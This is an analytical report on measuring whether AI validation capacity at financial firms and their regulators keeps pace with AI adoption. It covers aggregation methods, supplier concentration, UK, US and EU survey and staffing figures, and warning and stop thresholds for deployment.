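Firms should report counts and hours, not only percentages. If one firm has validated 95% of its systems and another 50%, a regulator can't calculate a combined figure without knowing how many systems each firm has.

The regulator also needs to adjust for differences in the hours that firms allow for each check. Suppose a second bank has the same AI systems as the example bank but half as many validators, and allows half as many hours for each check. Both banks report utilisation of 96%. If the regulator recalculates the second bank's workload using the example bank's hours, its utilisation rises to 192%. The second bank might have better testing tools, in which case 192% would overstate its utilisation. But the recalculation gives the regulator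 a reason to ask why the bank allows less time, which the reported figures alone would not.

### Adding the firms together

Suppose ten firms make up an industry. Nine small ones share 40% of its AI use and have each validated 95% of theirs. One large firm has the other 60% and has validated only half of it. The simple average across firms is

(9 × 95% + 50%) / 10 = 90.5%

but the share of all AI use that someone has validated is

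0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 50% = 68%

The simple average describes the typical firm and would be the better guide to how many firms need help. The use-weighted figure measures how much of the AI in use has been validated, which is what matters for the public. A regulator who saw only the simple average would think that less than a tenth of the AI was unvalidated, when the true share is almost a third.

The use-weighted figure can fall even when every firm validates a larger share of its AI. Suppose that a year later the small firms have validated 96% of their AI and the large firm has validated 55%, but the large firm's share of all use has grown from 60% to 75%. The combined figure is now 0.25 × 96% + 0.75 × 55%, or about 65%. The fall from 68% reflects a real change in the industry, because the firm that validates the smallest share of its AI now accounts for more of the total use.

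The result also depends on how the regulator measures use. If the large firm uses much of its AI to summarise meetings, it might have 60% of all systems but only 30% of the high-materiality ones. With the same validation rates, 81.5% of the industry's high-materiality systems would have been validated. The regulator should therefore calculate the figure separately for each level of materiality, and show the results for large and small firms alongside the total.

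Utilisation is particularly misleading when a regulator combines it across firms. Suppose two banks each have 7,000 hours of control work available in a quarter, and one needs 4,200 hours while the other needs 9,100. The second bank will leave 2,100 hours of work undone, because spare validators at the first can't clear the second's backlog. Yet the banks' combined utilisation is 95% (13,300 of 14,000 hours), which looks manageable. The regulator should add up the shortfalls without subtracting other firms' spare hours.

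### Risks from shared suppliers

Some risks don't appear in any firm's figures, so no method of adding up those figures will reveal them. Suppose 10,000 creditworthy people each apply for a loan at three banks, and each bank's AI wrongly refuses 5% of them. If the banks use unrelated models that make independent mistakes, all three will refuse only about one of the 10,000 people (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 10,000). If they use the same supplier's model with the same data, all three will refuse the same 500 people.

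Each bank would report the same error rate in both cases, and each might have validated its model properly. The extra harm comes from the overlap between their mistakes. In practice, the overlap would usually fall between these two cases, since banks set their own lending rules but even unrelated models tend to make mistakes on the same applicants.

Recovery plans can fail together too. Ten banks that rely on one fraud-screening supplier may all plan to switch to the same alternative if their current supplier fails. Each bank can test this plan successfully on its own, but the alternative supplier may not be able to take on all ten banks on the same day.

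A regulator can find such dependencies only by matching suppliers across firms, so the return should name the supplier. It should also name the underlying model, because different suppliers may use the same one. Suppose five companies each supply customer-service agents to two of ten banks, and four of the companies use the same model. Each company supplies only 20% of the banks, but a fault in that model could affect 80% of them.

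The Financial Stability Board suggests several indicators for this kind of risk, including the number of critical services that depend on one provider or on closely connected providers, the cost and time of switching, and the share of the sector's assets at firms whose critical operations rely on third-party AI. Few authorities assess how critical AI services are, and the Board found little evidence that any assess in depth how easily firms could replace them.

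UK data show high concentration in computing and growing concentration in models. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported in 2026, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The Financial Stability Board reports that the top three model providers accounted for 44% of named providers in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. These figures count relationships, so a supplier of meeting summaries counts as much as a supplier of payment controls.

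The UK can also oversee some suppliers directly. The Treasury has designated four companies as critical third parties: the European, Irish or British arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Regulators were due to begin overseeing them in July 2026. None is a stand-alone AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The oversight focuses on resilience, so it would be more likely to reveal a risk of outages than a model that wrongly rejects the same people at every bank.

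### The UK survey of October 2026

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) provides the most detailed public figures for an entire financial sector. Published on October 26, it reports a joint survey with the FCA, the fourth in a series that began in 2019. Participation was voluntary, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about agents.

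| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms responding | 118 | 196 |
| Respondents using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Third-party share of all AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| High-materiality share of all AI systems | 16% | 7% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | 35% | 53% |

The high-materiality share fell from 16% to 7%, but Wraight reports that the number of high-materiality systems rose. For both to be true, the total number of reported systems must have more than doubled, and most of the new ones must have been less material. Some of this growth came from surveying more firms, as the number of respondents rose by 66%.

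The shift to outside suppliers is more worrying for control because firms now buy a disproportionate share of their highly material systems. The shares in the table imply that a third-party system was about 1.1 times as likely as an in-house one to be highly material in 2024, and about 1.8 times as likely by 2026.

While 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI they had developed themselves, only 24% said the same of third-party AI, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. More than half (54%) found it difficult to apply model risk management to suppliers' models. A validator who can't examine a model's data or design can still test its outputs, but may need more hours to reach the same confidence.

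Firms were much more likely to have rules for AI than to keep checking it in use. Of those that completed the full survey, 94% had company-wide policies, principles or standards for AI. Only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported periodic reviews and tests for data leakage. A bank can write a policy once, but monitoring takes staff time for as long as the system runs. A regulator that asked only about policies would overestimate how well firms control their AI.

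The headline figure for agents is similarly uninformative. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents, but only 2% had broadly autonomous ones. In response to another question, 46% reported agents that act within predefined rules and 22% reported agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. No more than 9% used agents for sensitive tasks such as starting payments or executing trades, or planned to in the coming year. To see how risk is growing, a regulator would need to track these categories separately.

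The Bank of England and the FCA caution that differences in respondents and survey scope limit comparisons with earlier years. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) had 118 respondents, including 50 UK banks and 19 insurers. If the larger 2026 group includes more small firms that mostly buy their AI, the third-party share could rise without any firm changing what it does. The regulators could test this by publishing the trend for only the firms that answered both surveys.

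The regulators also describe the results as evidence about participating firms, not a comprehensive assessment of the sector. If half of the 105 full respondents (about 52 firms) monitor their AI, the share among all 196 respondents could be anywhere from 27 to 73%, because the other 91 might all monitor theirs or none might. Both extremes are unlikely, but firms with better controls were probably more willing to fill in the longer form. The firms that never responded add more uncertainty.

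The choice of questions is the biggest limitation for measuring whether safety capacity keeps pace with AI adoption. The published figures show how many firms have a given control, and a firm counts as having monitoring whether it monitors two systems or two hundred. If a firm doubled its number of AI systems and monitored none of the new ones, its answer would stay the same.

### What UK supervisors found

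A week before the survey came out, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice. It draws on the FCA's supervisory work, contact with industry and AI Lab, where firms can test AI with the regulator's support. According to a Latham & Watkins article in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), it covers the treatment of customers, including vulnerable ones, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. A parliamentary committee had asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year.

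A press alert in *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) summarised the FCA paper's findings as "weak oversight, unclear accountability and monitoring gaps", and said that governance lagged behind deployment. This is the alert's wording, not the FCA's. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, highlighted another concern that fits the survey well, because so many firms depend on suppliers' assurances.

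The survey gives percentages, but they depend on firms' descriptions of themselves. The paper complements them with examples of what practices look like, though these can't show how common a weakness is. Lawyers quoted in Law360 UK's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* say the FCA detected failings at more than 200 companies. We can't calculate a failure rate from that number without knowing how many companies the FCA looked at and how it chose them.

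The FCA's warning that AI is revealing cyber flaws faster than firms can address them comes closer to comparing growth with capacity. The warning came from a September review (MLex, *Financial firms struggle to address AI-discovered cyber flaws, UK FCA says*, 2026), which summarises what firms told the FCA (A&O Shearman, *UK FCA findings on frontier AI and cyber resilience*, 2026). The finding is credible because firms have little reason to exaggerate their own backlogs. However, a regulator would need quarterly counts of flaws found and repaired to tell whether the gap is widening.

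### US hospitals

American hospitals are a useful comparison because a national survey covers both their use of predictive models and whether they check those models. The models predict, for example, which patients are likely to deteriorate or miss an appointment. A model that worked well where its developer tested it may do worse at a hospital with older patients or different record-keeping, so each hospital needs to compare the model's predictions with what happened to its own patients.

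*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. Of these hospitals, 65% used predictive models. Among those users, 61% had checked their models for accuracy on local data, but only 44% had done so for bias. About a quarter of all hospitals were therefore using models without a local accuracy check, and more than a third without a local bias check.

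Hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system were more likely to do these checks. In the earlier example, by contrast, the large firm was the weak one. A figure weighted by use would barely reflect small, poorer hospitals, although their patients may face the greatest risk from unchecked models. A health regulator should therefore publish results by hospital size and resources as well as a national total.

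The results look better in the following year's survey, which the US government's health technology office, ASTP/ONC (2025), analysed in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023–2024*. The share of hospitals using predictive AI rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. Among those using it in 2024, 82% evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias and 79% evaluated it after it went into use.

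These figures probably aren't fully comparable with those of Nong and colleagues, since the two analyses differ slightly on use in 2023, which suggests that they handled the data differently. If the figures were fully comparable, they would show checking growing much faster than use. Hospitals may also have become more willing to say that they evaluate their AI as the subject gained attention. Still, checks for bias rose from 44% to 74%, and at least some of such a large increase is probably real.

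Both studies count hospitals, so they can't show whether checking keeps up with the number of models inside each one. A hospital that went from five models to 30 could still count as evaluating its AI while checking a smaller share of its models. Hospitals also depend heavily on a few suppliers. Nong and colleagues found that 79% of hospitals with predictive models got them from the company that provides their electronic health records. If such a company updates a model that hundreds of hospitals use, a national survey won't reveal how many of them tested the new version. To find out, a regulator would need to know which hospitals use which model and when each last checked it.

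## Measuring the regulator's own capacity

A regulator that collects returns on AI from hundreds of firms needs people to read them, visit the firms and check the answers. Its capacity can fall behind AI use just as a bank's can, and the regulator can measure that gap in much the same way.

### How often examiners can visit

Suppose a regulator supervises 300 firms and has ten AI specialists, or one for every 30 firms. Each specialist has 40 working weeks a year for examinations, and examining one firm's AI takes six person-weeks. The team has 400 person-weeks a year, enough for about 67 examinations, so it needs about 4.5 years to examine every firm once.

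If each firm's use of AI doubles every year, it grows about 23-fold in the 4.5 years between visits. When the examiners return, fewer than one in 20 of the firm's AI systems will have existed at the time of their last visit. Even at 69% a year, the growth rate in the latest US federal count, use would grow about 11-fold.

Examinations also create follow-up work. If each one produces three findings and checking each repair takes half a person-week, an examination takes 7.5 person-weeks in total. The team can then complete only 53 a year, and the cycle lengthens to 5.6 years. Skipping the checks would keep the cycle shorter, but nobody would know whether firms had fixed the 200 faults found each year. A regulator should therefore report the age of its open findings alongside the length of its cycle and, as banks do, keep each finding open until someone confirms the repair.

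The cycle also doesn't show how much of a firm's AI the examiners look at. Suppose the 300 firms have 6,000 high-materiality systems and the examiners test five in each examination. The team then tests about 335 systems a year, or 5.6% of the total. If the number of systems doubles, the share falls to 2.8%, even though the team does the same amount of work.

The regulator would need 45 specialists to visit every firm once a year. At that rate, the number of systems at each firm would only double between visits. But to keep testing the same share of systems in the same way, the regulator would have to double its staff every year, which no regulator can do for long.

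If the regulator learns about a firm's AI only from visits every 4.5 years, its information is on average more than two years old. Halfway between visits, a firm has nearly five times as much AI as the regulator has on file.

### Getting more from ten specialists

The regulator can choose firms by risk instead of visiting them all equally often. Suppose 30 of the firms have 60% of the high-materiality systems. Examining these 30 every year takes 180 person-weeks and leaves enough time for about 37 of the other 270. The team then visits firms with about 65% of the high-materiality systems each year, compared with 22% under equal rotation. But the other 270 firms wait more than seven years between visits, so the regulator should pick some of them at random each year, in case its information about risk is wrong.

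Automated returns can provide that information, but only if they don't take up too much of the specialists' time. If specialists spent two hours on each of 1,200 quarterly returns, they would use 60 person-weeks, the equivalent of ten examinations. If software checks the returns and sends only a tenth of them to a specialist, the specialists need only six person-weeks. The returns may also save a week of fact-finding at each firm.

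Regulators can share examinations too. Suppose another regulator also supervises 150 of the 300 firms, and each regulator leads the examination at 75 of those. The first regulator then examines 75 fewer firms, but spends half a week reading each of the other regulator's reports.

| Approach | Time between visits | Growth in AI use between visits, if it doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rotation | 4.5 years | 23-fold |
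| Risk-based selection | 1 year for 30 firms, 7.4 years for the rest | 2-fold for 30 firms, 164-fold for the rest |
| Automated returns | 3.8 years | 14-fold |
| Shared examinations | 3.5 years | 11-fold |
| Automated returns and shared examinations | 3 years | 8-fold |

Returns also help between visits, because the regulator can see a firm's AI use rise within a quarter and examine that firm sooner. This may help more than the shorter cycle.

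### Legal power to inspect suppliers

In the October survey of UK financial firms, suppliers provided 53% of high-materiality systems. A regulator that can examine only the firms can test how they use these systems, but it may not be able to see the training data or the suppliers' own tests.

Inspecting suppliers can also save time. Suppose 60 firms use the same supplier's credit model, and examining it takes one person-week at each firm, or 60 person-weeks per cycle. Examining the supplier once might take 15 person-weeks. If examiners still spend two person-days at each firm checking how it uses the model, the total is 39 person-weeks.

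Regulators have very different powers over suppliers.

| Regulator | Suppliers it can oversee directly | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| US federal bank regulators | Companies that perform certain services for banks | The same powers as if the bank performed the service itself |
| US credit union regulator | None | Only how credit unions manage their suppliers |
| UK financial regulators | Nine designated companies | The resilience of particular services |
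| EU AI Office | Developers of general-purpose AI models | Documents, access to models, corrective measures and fines |

The UK's first four designated suppliers, all cloud and technology companies, came under joint oversight in July. On November 17, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. The regime covers only the resilience of the services designated companies provide to UK finance, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

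EU financial supervisors have a similar regime under DORA and published their first list of critical technology suppliers in November 2025, according to Katten's *ESAs Publish List of Critical ICT Third Party Service Providers*.

A regulator can measure its legal reach as the share of high-materiality systems whose supplier it has the legal power to inspect. It should also report how many suppliers it inspects each year, because the power to inspect adds little to its capacity if it never uses it.

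### The Cambridge survey

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, is the largest recent survey of regulators and AI. It covers 628 organisations, including 352 financial firms and 130 central banks and other financial authorities. About 40% of the firms reported advanced adoption of AI, meaning they were expanding its use or transforming their work with it, compared with 20% of the authorities. Another 48% of authorities were still exploring AI or barely using it. In advanced economies, 33% of authorities reported advanced adoption, compared with 10% in emerging and developing economies.

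The survey measures how much regulators and firms use AI, so it does not show that regulators are half as capable as the industry they supervise. A regulator that uses AI to summarise meetings may have nobody who can test a credit model, while one that uses no AI might employ five former bank validators who can. Regulators and banks also have different jobs, so there is no reason a regulator would need to use as much AI as a bank.

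The survey's figures on shortages need the same caution, because they concern authorities' own adoption of AI, not their supervision of firms. Among authorities, 48% named a lack of training and 47% a lack of talent as constraints on that adoption. The skills needed for adoption and supervision probably overlap, since someone who can build an AI tool is likely to be better at examining one.

A regulator can also add supervisory capacity directly by using AI itself. The Federal Reserve uses it to search the documents that examiners collect at a bank, which usually number from 100 to more than 1,000. Officials told GAO that it had made examiners more productive. The measure of this gain is the person-weeks saved per examination, after subtracting the time staff spend checking the tool's results.

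Only 24% of authorities in the Cambridge survey collected data on how much firms use AI, 16% on model risk and governance, and 5% on discrimination or systemic bias. An authority without such data will struggle to choose which firms to examine first. Most authorities (79%) said that investing in supervisory tools, skills and test environments should be a priority, though organisations have an incentive to say they need more money.

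A regulator could test its examiners' ability more directly by giving them a file on a fictional bank whose AI has known faults and counting how many of the faults they find. The test would take a few days and would also show which skills to hire for.

### US financial regulators

GAO reviewed seven US federal financial regulators in May 2025. Most said their existing legal powers were generally sufficient to supervise AI. The regulators usually look at AI within broader examinations, when their planning identifies it as relevant. GAO also found they were training staff, hiring people with knowledge of AI and setting up working groups. These efforts are inputs, and they don't show how much of the industry's AI the regulators examine.

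The OCC reviewed the use of AI at seven large banks from 2019 to 2023, an average of fewer than two banks a year. It issued no "matters requiring attention", its term for formal findings that a bank must address. Yet some of the banks had rated AI models as low risk, which can mean less frequent checks, and all seven provided limited information on how they tested for bias. A count of formal findings would not have included these weaknesses.

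The OCC had issued 17 such findings about AI since fiscal 2020, about three or four a year. That could mean banks managed AI well or examiners seldom looked at it closely. To tell which, one would need to know how many AI systems examiners tested and how many of the 17 findings remain open.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission examined about 30 investment advisers in 2023, partly to decide which firms needed a closer look, much like the risk-based selection described above. Most of the advisers had no comprehensive policies for AI, and several had misrepresented their use of it.

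The clearest gap was at the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions, which are member-owned lenders. Its guidance on model risk dated from October 2016 and covered only models of interest-rate risk, although credit unions now also use models to approve loans and detect fraud. The agency also cannot examine credit unions' suppliers, which matters because credit unions typically lack the resources to build AI themselves. In 2015, GAO asked Congress to consider giving the NCUA the power to examine suppliers, but Congress had not done so by February 2025. The NCUA's chairman replied that the power could reduce the quality and quantity of services that suppliers offer credit unions. That is a real drawback, but without the power the agency must rely on what each credit union can learn from its supplier.

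GAO's findings also predate SR 26-2. In 2025 the three main bank regulators had model risk guidance that applied to every type of model, and GAO judged that its principles generally matched the leading practices of NIST, the US standards agency. SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, the fastest-growing systems, so GAO's judgment no longer applies to them.

### The UK Treasury Committee and the regulators' replies

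On January 20, 2026, the British parliament's Treasury Committee published the report *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, which accused the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI while more than three quarters of UK financial firms were using it. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said the three institutions were responsible for ensuring that the financial system's safety mechanisms kept pace (FStech, *Treasury Committee demands AI stress tests as finance sector risks crisis*).

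The committee asked for AI-specific stress tests and for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026. All three institutions rejected the "wait and see" label in replies published in April, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026).

In the Bank of England's reply, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) listed work that included a survey of AI use every two years, three roundtables with firms and two sessions with chief risk officers. The Bank had also made AI a priority for its supervisors in 2026. Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable and said the Bank was analysing AI scenarios and adding some to its cyber and operational tests.

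Breeden's description of the Bank's activities is good evidence that it was not simply waiting, but much weaker evidence that supervision was keeping pace, because it included no numbers for AI specialists, AI examinations or open findings. Hillier's committee could have asked for those numbers, which would be harder to dispute than a label. Also, if AI use doubles every year, it quadruples between one two-yearly survey and the next.

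The regulators have acted on several of the committee's points since then. The Treasury has begun designating suppliers, and the FCA has published its examples of good and poor practice. But none of the nine designated suppliers is mainly an AI developer.

### Staffing at the EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), since August 2, 2026, the office has been able to demand documents and access to models, require changes, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

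The office's staff has grown, though not mainly in enforcement. *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) counted about 85 people in December 2024, about 30 of them implementing the AI Act. Voss, a member of the European Parliament, thought that work needed more than 200. By July 2026 the office had 145 staff in six teams, according to a Commission official cited in the Tech Policy Press article *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. In the same article, Touzet, a commentator who wants the office to use its powers early, put the number working on enforcement at about 35.

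The AI Office's total staff grew by about 70% in 19 months, while the number working directly on the rules may have risen only from 30 to 35. The figures of 30 and 35 come from different people and may not count the same jobs. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives a third figure, but it covers a different group, the staff working on AI safety. The office could make the trend clear by publishing the number of people in each role every year.

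Reporting vacancies in key posts would also help. Transformer reported in *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* that the office, when it had just over 125 staff, had still not appointed a head of its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser, who was meant to evaluate general-purpose models. These two vacancies barely change the headcount, but they could delay every decision that needs approval from the people in those posts.

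If the 35 enforcement staff concentrated on ten developers, as Touzet's advice to focus on a small number of companies would suggest, each developer would have 3.5 people watching it. That is about a hundred times the ratio in the example of a bank regulator with ten specialists for 300 firms. But a fault in one developer's model can reach thousands of firms, and testing the model may take far longer than examining one bank's use of it.

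The think tank Pour Demain found the EU AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* That is more than four times Touzet's estimate of the current enforcement team's size.

National authorities share enforcement of the AI Act and received powers on the same date, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*. The main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit models, do not apply until December 2027. Each authority can use the remaining year to compare the number of these systems in its country with the number of people it has to examine them.

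### Whether technology-neutral supervision is enough

Many regulators believe they can supervise AI well by applying the same rules to it as to any other technology. If a bank's refusal of a loan is unlawful when a clerk makes the decision, it is also unlawful when a model does. Rules written this way don't become obsolete when firms move from statistical models to agents, and regulators don't have to agree on a definition of AI before acting.

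There is decent evidence that such rules can apply to AI. GAO reports that in 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces US consumer finance law, took action against a large bank whose automated fraud detection had unlawfully frozen customers' accounts. This did not require a new law. In Britain, the FCA's Mills Review considered how AI will change retail finance and left the main existing regimes in place, including the one that makes senior managers personally responsible, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

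Breeden also cites support from industry, including the many respondents to a 2022 discussion paper who saw no regulatory barriers to safe and responsible adoption of AI. This support is less persuasive because it suggests that the rules don't stop firms from using AI, not that supervisors would notice if firms used it badly.

The evidence against relying on existing technology-neutral rules is strongest where those rules have gaps. The NCUA can apply its ordinary powers to AI, but they don't let it examine suppliers. SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI by name, so it isn't technology-neutral for them. In the Cambridge survey, 79% of authorities and 69% of firms wanted regulators to clarify or update their guidance on AI, which suggests that many of them struggle to work out what general rules require.

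The regulator in the example would have a 4.5-year cycle even if its rules were complete and clear, because the cycle depends on the number of specialists, the number of firms and the length of an examination. New rules written for AI wouldn't shorten the cycle, and if checking compliance with them added a week to each examination, it would lengthen to more than five years unless the regulator also hired more people.

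## Setting limits on deployment when capacity falls behind

The example bank's utilisation rises from 96% to 126% over the year, and reporting the rise will not by itself stop it. The bank needs to decide what it will do at each utilisation level before a team with a finished product asks for an exception.

The bank can set two levels for each measure. At the warning level, a named person has to find the cause and propose a remedy by a set date. At the stopping level, the bank launches no more systems that depend on the failing control. Systems already in use keep running unless they are faulty themselves.

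### Setting levels from tolerable harm

In the earlier example, a loan model wrongly refused 40 people a day. If the bank decides that it can tolerate at most 400 wrongful refusals from one fault, its staff have ten days to detect and contain it:

longest acceptable time = tolerable harm / harm per day

A payment agent that sends 30 wrong payments a minute reaches a tolerance of 300 in ten minutes. Staff needed 20 minutes to revoke the agent's access, so they would exceed the tolerance even if they detected the fault instantly. The agent therefore needs an automatic cut-off.

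Past averages are a poor basis for limits. The bank's mean time to detect was 37.8 days, and a limit at that level would allow about 1,500 wrongful refusals. Averages also rise as the problem worsens. Suppose the bank sets its utilisation limit at 20% above the average of the previous three quarters. The first three quarters average 105.4%, so the limit for the fourth is 126.5%, and actual utilisation of 126.1% is within it.

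Five measures cover most of what the bank needs to watch, and each needs its own reasoning:

- **Detection.** Acceptable times range from minutes to weeks, so the bank sets one for each material system. For the summary, it counts the share of incidents that took more than 30 days to detect, with a warning above 10% and a stop above 25%.
- **Catch rate.** The chatbot produces about 50 faulty replies a quarter. If the bank would accept ten reaching customers, the AI tool that reviews the replies has to catch 80%, which becomes the warning level. If 20 would be intolerable, the stop comes below 60%.
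- **Coverage.** With 400 systems on the register, 90% coverage means that about 44 are missing and 75% means about 133. If a tenth of those are highly material, some four or 13 important systems are running unchecked. The bank sets its warning at 90% and its stop at 75%.
- **Backlog age.** For medium-materiality systems, the bank warns when a review is 90 days late and stops at 180 days, when the two-year gap between checks has grown by a quarter. High-materiality systems get half as long.
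- **Utilisation.** The stop is at 100%, because above that the queue cannot clear. The warning has to come early enough for the bank to respond. Utilisation grows by 9.5% a quarter, so if hiring and training take two quarters, the warning can be no higher than 83%. The bank rounds this down to 80%.

### The second-quarter report

On June 30 the register holds 529 systems, up from 460 three months earlier, and the team has a backlog of 378 hours of work. Suppose that the team has kept launches on time by postponing reviews, and that the oldest postponed review, of a medium-materiality system, was due on May 15.

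| Measure | Warning | Stop | Latest figure | Status and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory coverage | Below 90% | Below 75% | 80% | Warning: the register's owner searches the departments with the most gaps by August 31 |
| Utilisation | Above 80% | Above 100% | 105% | Stop: the chief risk officer cuts third-quarter launches from 79 to 63 by July 7 |
| Oldest overdue review (medium materiality) | Over 90 days | Over 180 days | 46 days | Within limits |
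| Incidents that took over 30 days to detect | Above 10% | Above 25% | 40% | Stop: no high-materiality launches without live monitoring; the head of operations adds it to the ten existing systems that lack it by September 30 |
| Catch rate for chatbot replies | Below 80% | Below 60% | 80% | Barely within limits: testers plant more faults by September 30 |

The detection figure covers incidents that began between January and March, because more recent ones are still being discovered. Below the table, the page should list every exception, downgrade and change of definition since the last report. Only the board's risk committee should be able to grant an exception to a stop, and each exception should have an end date.

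The bank's overall status should be that of its worst measure. Some boards would prefer a single score, but an average can hide a serious weakness. If four measures score 95 out of 100 and detection scores 20, the average is 80, which looks healthy even though faults run for months. Strong controls elsewhere don't make up for weak detection, because a complete register doesn't help a customer harmed by a fault that nobody has noticed.

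This rule produces more false alarms. If each of five independent measures has a 5% chance of a false warning in any quarter, the chance of at least one is 23%. That is tolerable for warnings, which only start an investigation. Before a stop based on a small sample, such as 40 planted faults, the bank should quickly repeat the test unless the possible harm is severe.

### When the bank crosses each limit

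If nobody acts on the report, the bank crosses its limits at very different times.

| Measure | Warning | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | First quarter | Not crossed, though the margin of error extends to 74% |
| Utilisation | First quarter | Second quarter |
| Backlog age | Third quarter (138 days) | Fourth quarter (230 days) |
| Detection | Second quarter (April) | Second quarter (May) |
| Catch rate | First quarter (70%) | Not crossed overall |

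The capacity shortfall shows up in utilisation two quarters before it shows up in backlog age. A bank that tracked only its oldest overdue item would keep launching systems until the end of the year.

Two of the stops should have come in the first quarter. The three specialists in generative and agentic systems were already at 143% of their hours, so the bank should have limited launches of those systems then. The chatbot's reviewing tool caught only 45% of the misleading advice, well below the stopping level. A stop should take effect when the bank crosses a limit, without waiting for the report. The bank had crossed the detection limit by mid-May, six weeks before the report was due, because three of the nine known incidents from the first quarter had taken more than 30 days to find.

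### Hiring, simplifying or slowing down

By the fourth quarter, the bank has 10,220 hours of work and 8,103 hours of capacity. Reviews account for about 3,650 hours of the work, and a new system takes 72 hours on average. The number of new systems the team can validate is therefore

supportable intake = (available hours − review hours) / hours per new system

or (8,103 − 3,650) / 72, which is about 62. The bank had planned 91. To clear the 1,548 hours left over from earlier quarters as well, it would have to cut its intake to 40. If reviews lag behind launches and stay at 2,400 hours, the team could validate 79 new systems, but only until the reviews catch up.

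| Response | Fourth-quarter utilisation | Takes effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire seven more validators | 97% | After about two quarters | The bank needs three or four more the next quarter |
| Halve the hours for low-materiality systems | 118% | Within weeks | More faults in small systems go unnoticed |
| Cut new systems from 91 to 62 | 100% | At once | 29 projects wait |

Simplifying the low-risk work is the most popular of these options and helps the least. Even if the bank stopped checking low-materiality systems, utilisation would still be 110%. Simplification would have helped more in the second quarter, when halving the hours spent on those checks would have cut utilisation from 105% to 98%.

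Hiring solves the problem only if it continues, and Frame and colleagues' results for banks that hired quickly suggest that it can also create new problems.

Slowing deployment works immediately, but the bank must postpone more systems if it starts later. In the second quarter, postponing about five of 69 new systems would have been enough. By the fourth, the bank would have had to postpone either 29 systems of average size or seven of its nine new high-materiality ones. Because systems need different amounts of validation, the bank should limit the validation hours each business line can use and let the line choose its most valuable projects. A limit on the number of systems would encourage teams to submit fewer but larger ones.

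The bank will probably need all three measures. Adding three validators and halving the hours spent on low-materiality systems would still leave a gap of about 400 hours in the fourth quarter, which the bank could close by postponing about six systems. The new validators will be ready by then only if the bank starts hiring when utilisation reaches the warning level.

### The Federal Reserve and Wells Fargo

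In February 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, from increasing its total assets because of what the Fed called "widespread consumer abuses", according to RegReport's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). Better Markets' *The Fed removed the asset cap imposed on Wells Fargo* (2025) reports that Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, explicitly made the bank's expansion depend on its controls.

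The Federal Reserve (2025) says Wells Fargo had to improve its governance and risk management and complete an outside review of the improvements before the cap could be removed. Wells Fargo (2025) says the conditions covered its board's effectiveness and its compliance and operational risk programmes. The Fed also made its own assessment before lifting the cap on June 3, 2025, after more than seven years (Bloomberg, *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth*, 2025). Other parts of the 2018 order remained in force.

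The bank's legal troubles continued after the cap took effect. A letter from House Financial Services Committee Democrats lists later actions, including a $385 million insurance settlement in 2019 and a $35 million fine from the Securities and Exchange Commission. These are weak evidence that the cap failed, because penalties often come years after the misconduct.

An asset cap is a weak limit on AI deployment because a bank can double its AI systems without increasing its assets. The more useful part of the case is the conditions for lifting the cap, which required someone outside the bank to confirm that the controls had improved.

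### The FAA and Boeing

On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Investigators linked the failure to missing bolts and to inadequate training and oversight at Boeing, according to FLYING's *Boeing Allowed to Increase 737 Max Production*. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 aircraft a month. It promised not to approve an increase until Boeing had resolved its quality control problems, as Runway Girl Network (2025) reports.

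Boeing and the FAA agreed on six quality indicators, which they check every month and use to decide on production rate increases, according to AirInsight. They did not let good scores on five indicators make up for a bad score on the sixth. In mid-2025, Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said one indicator was still below its threshold and that Boeing would fix it before asking for a higher rate. Aerospace America reported that he did not name the indicator.

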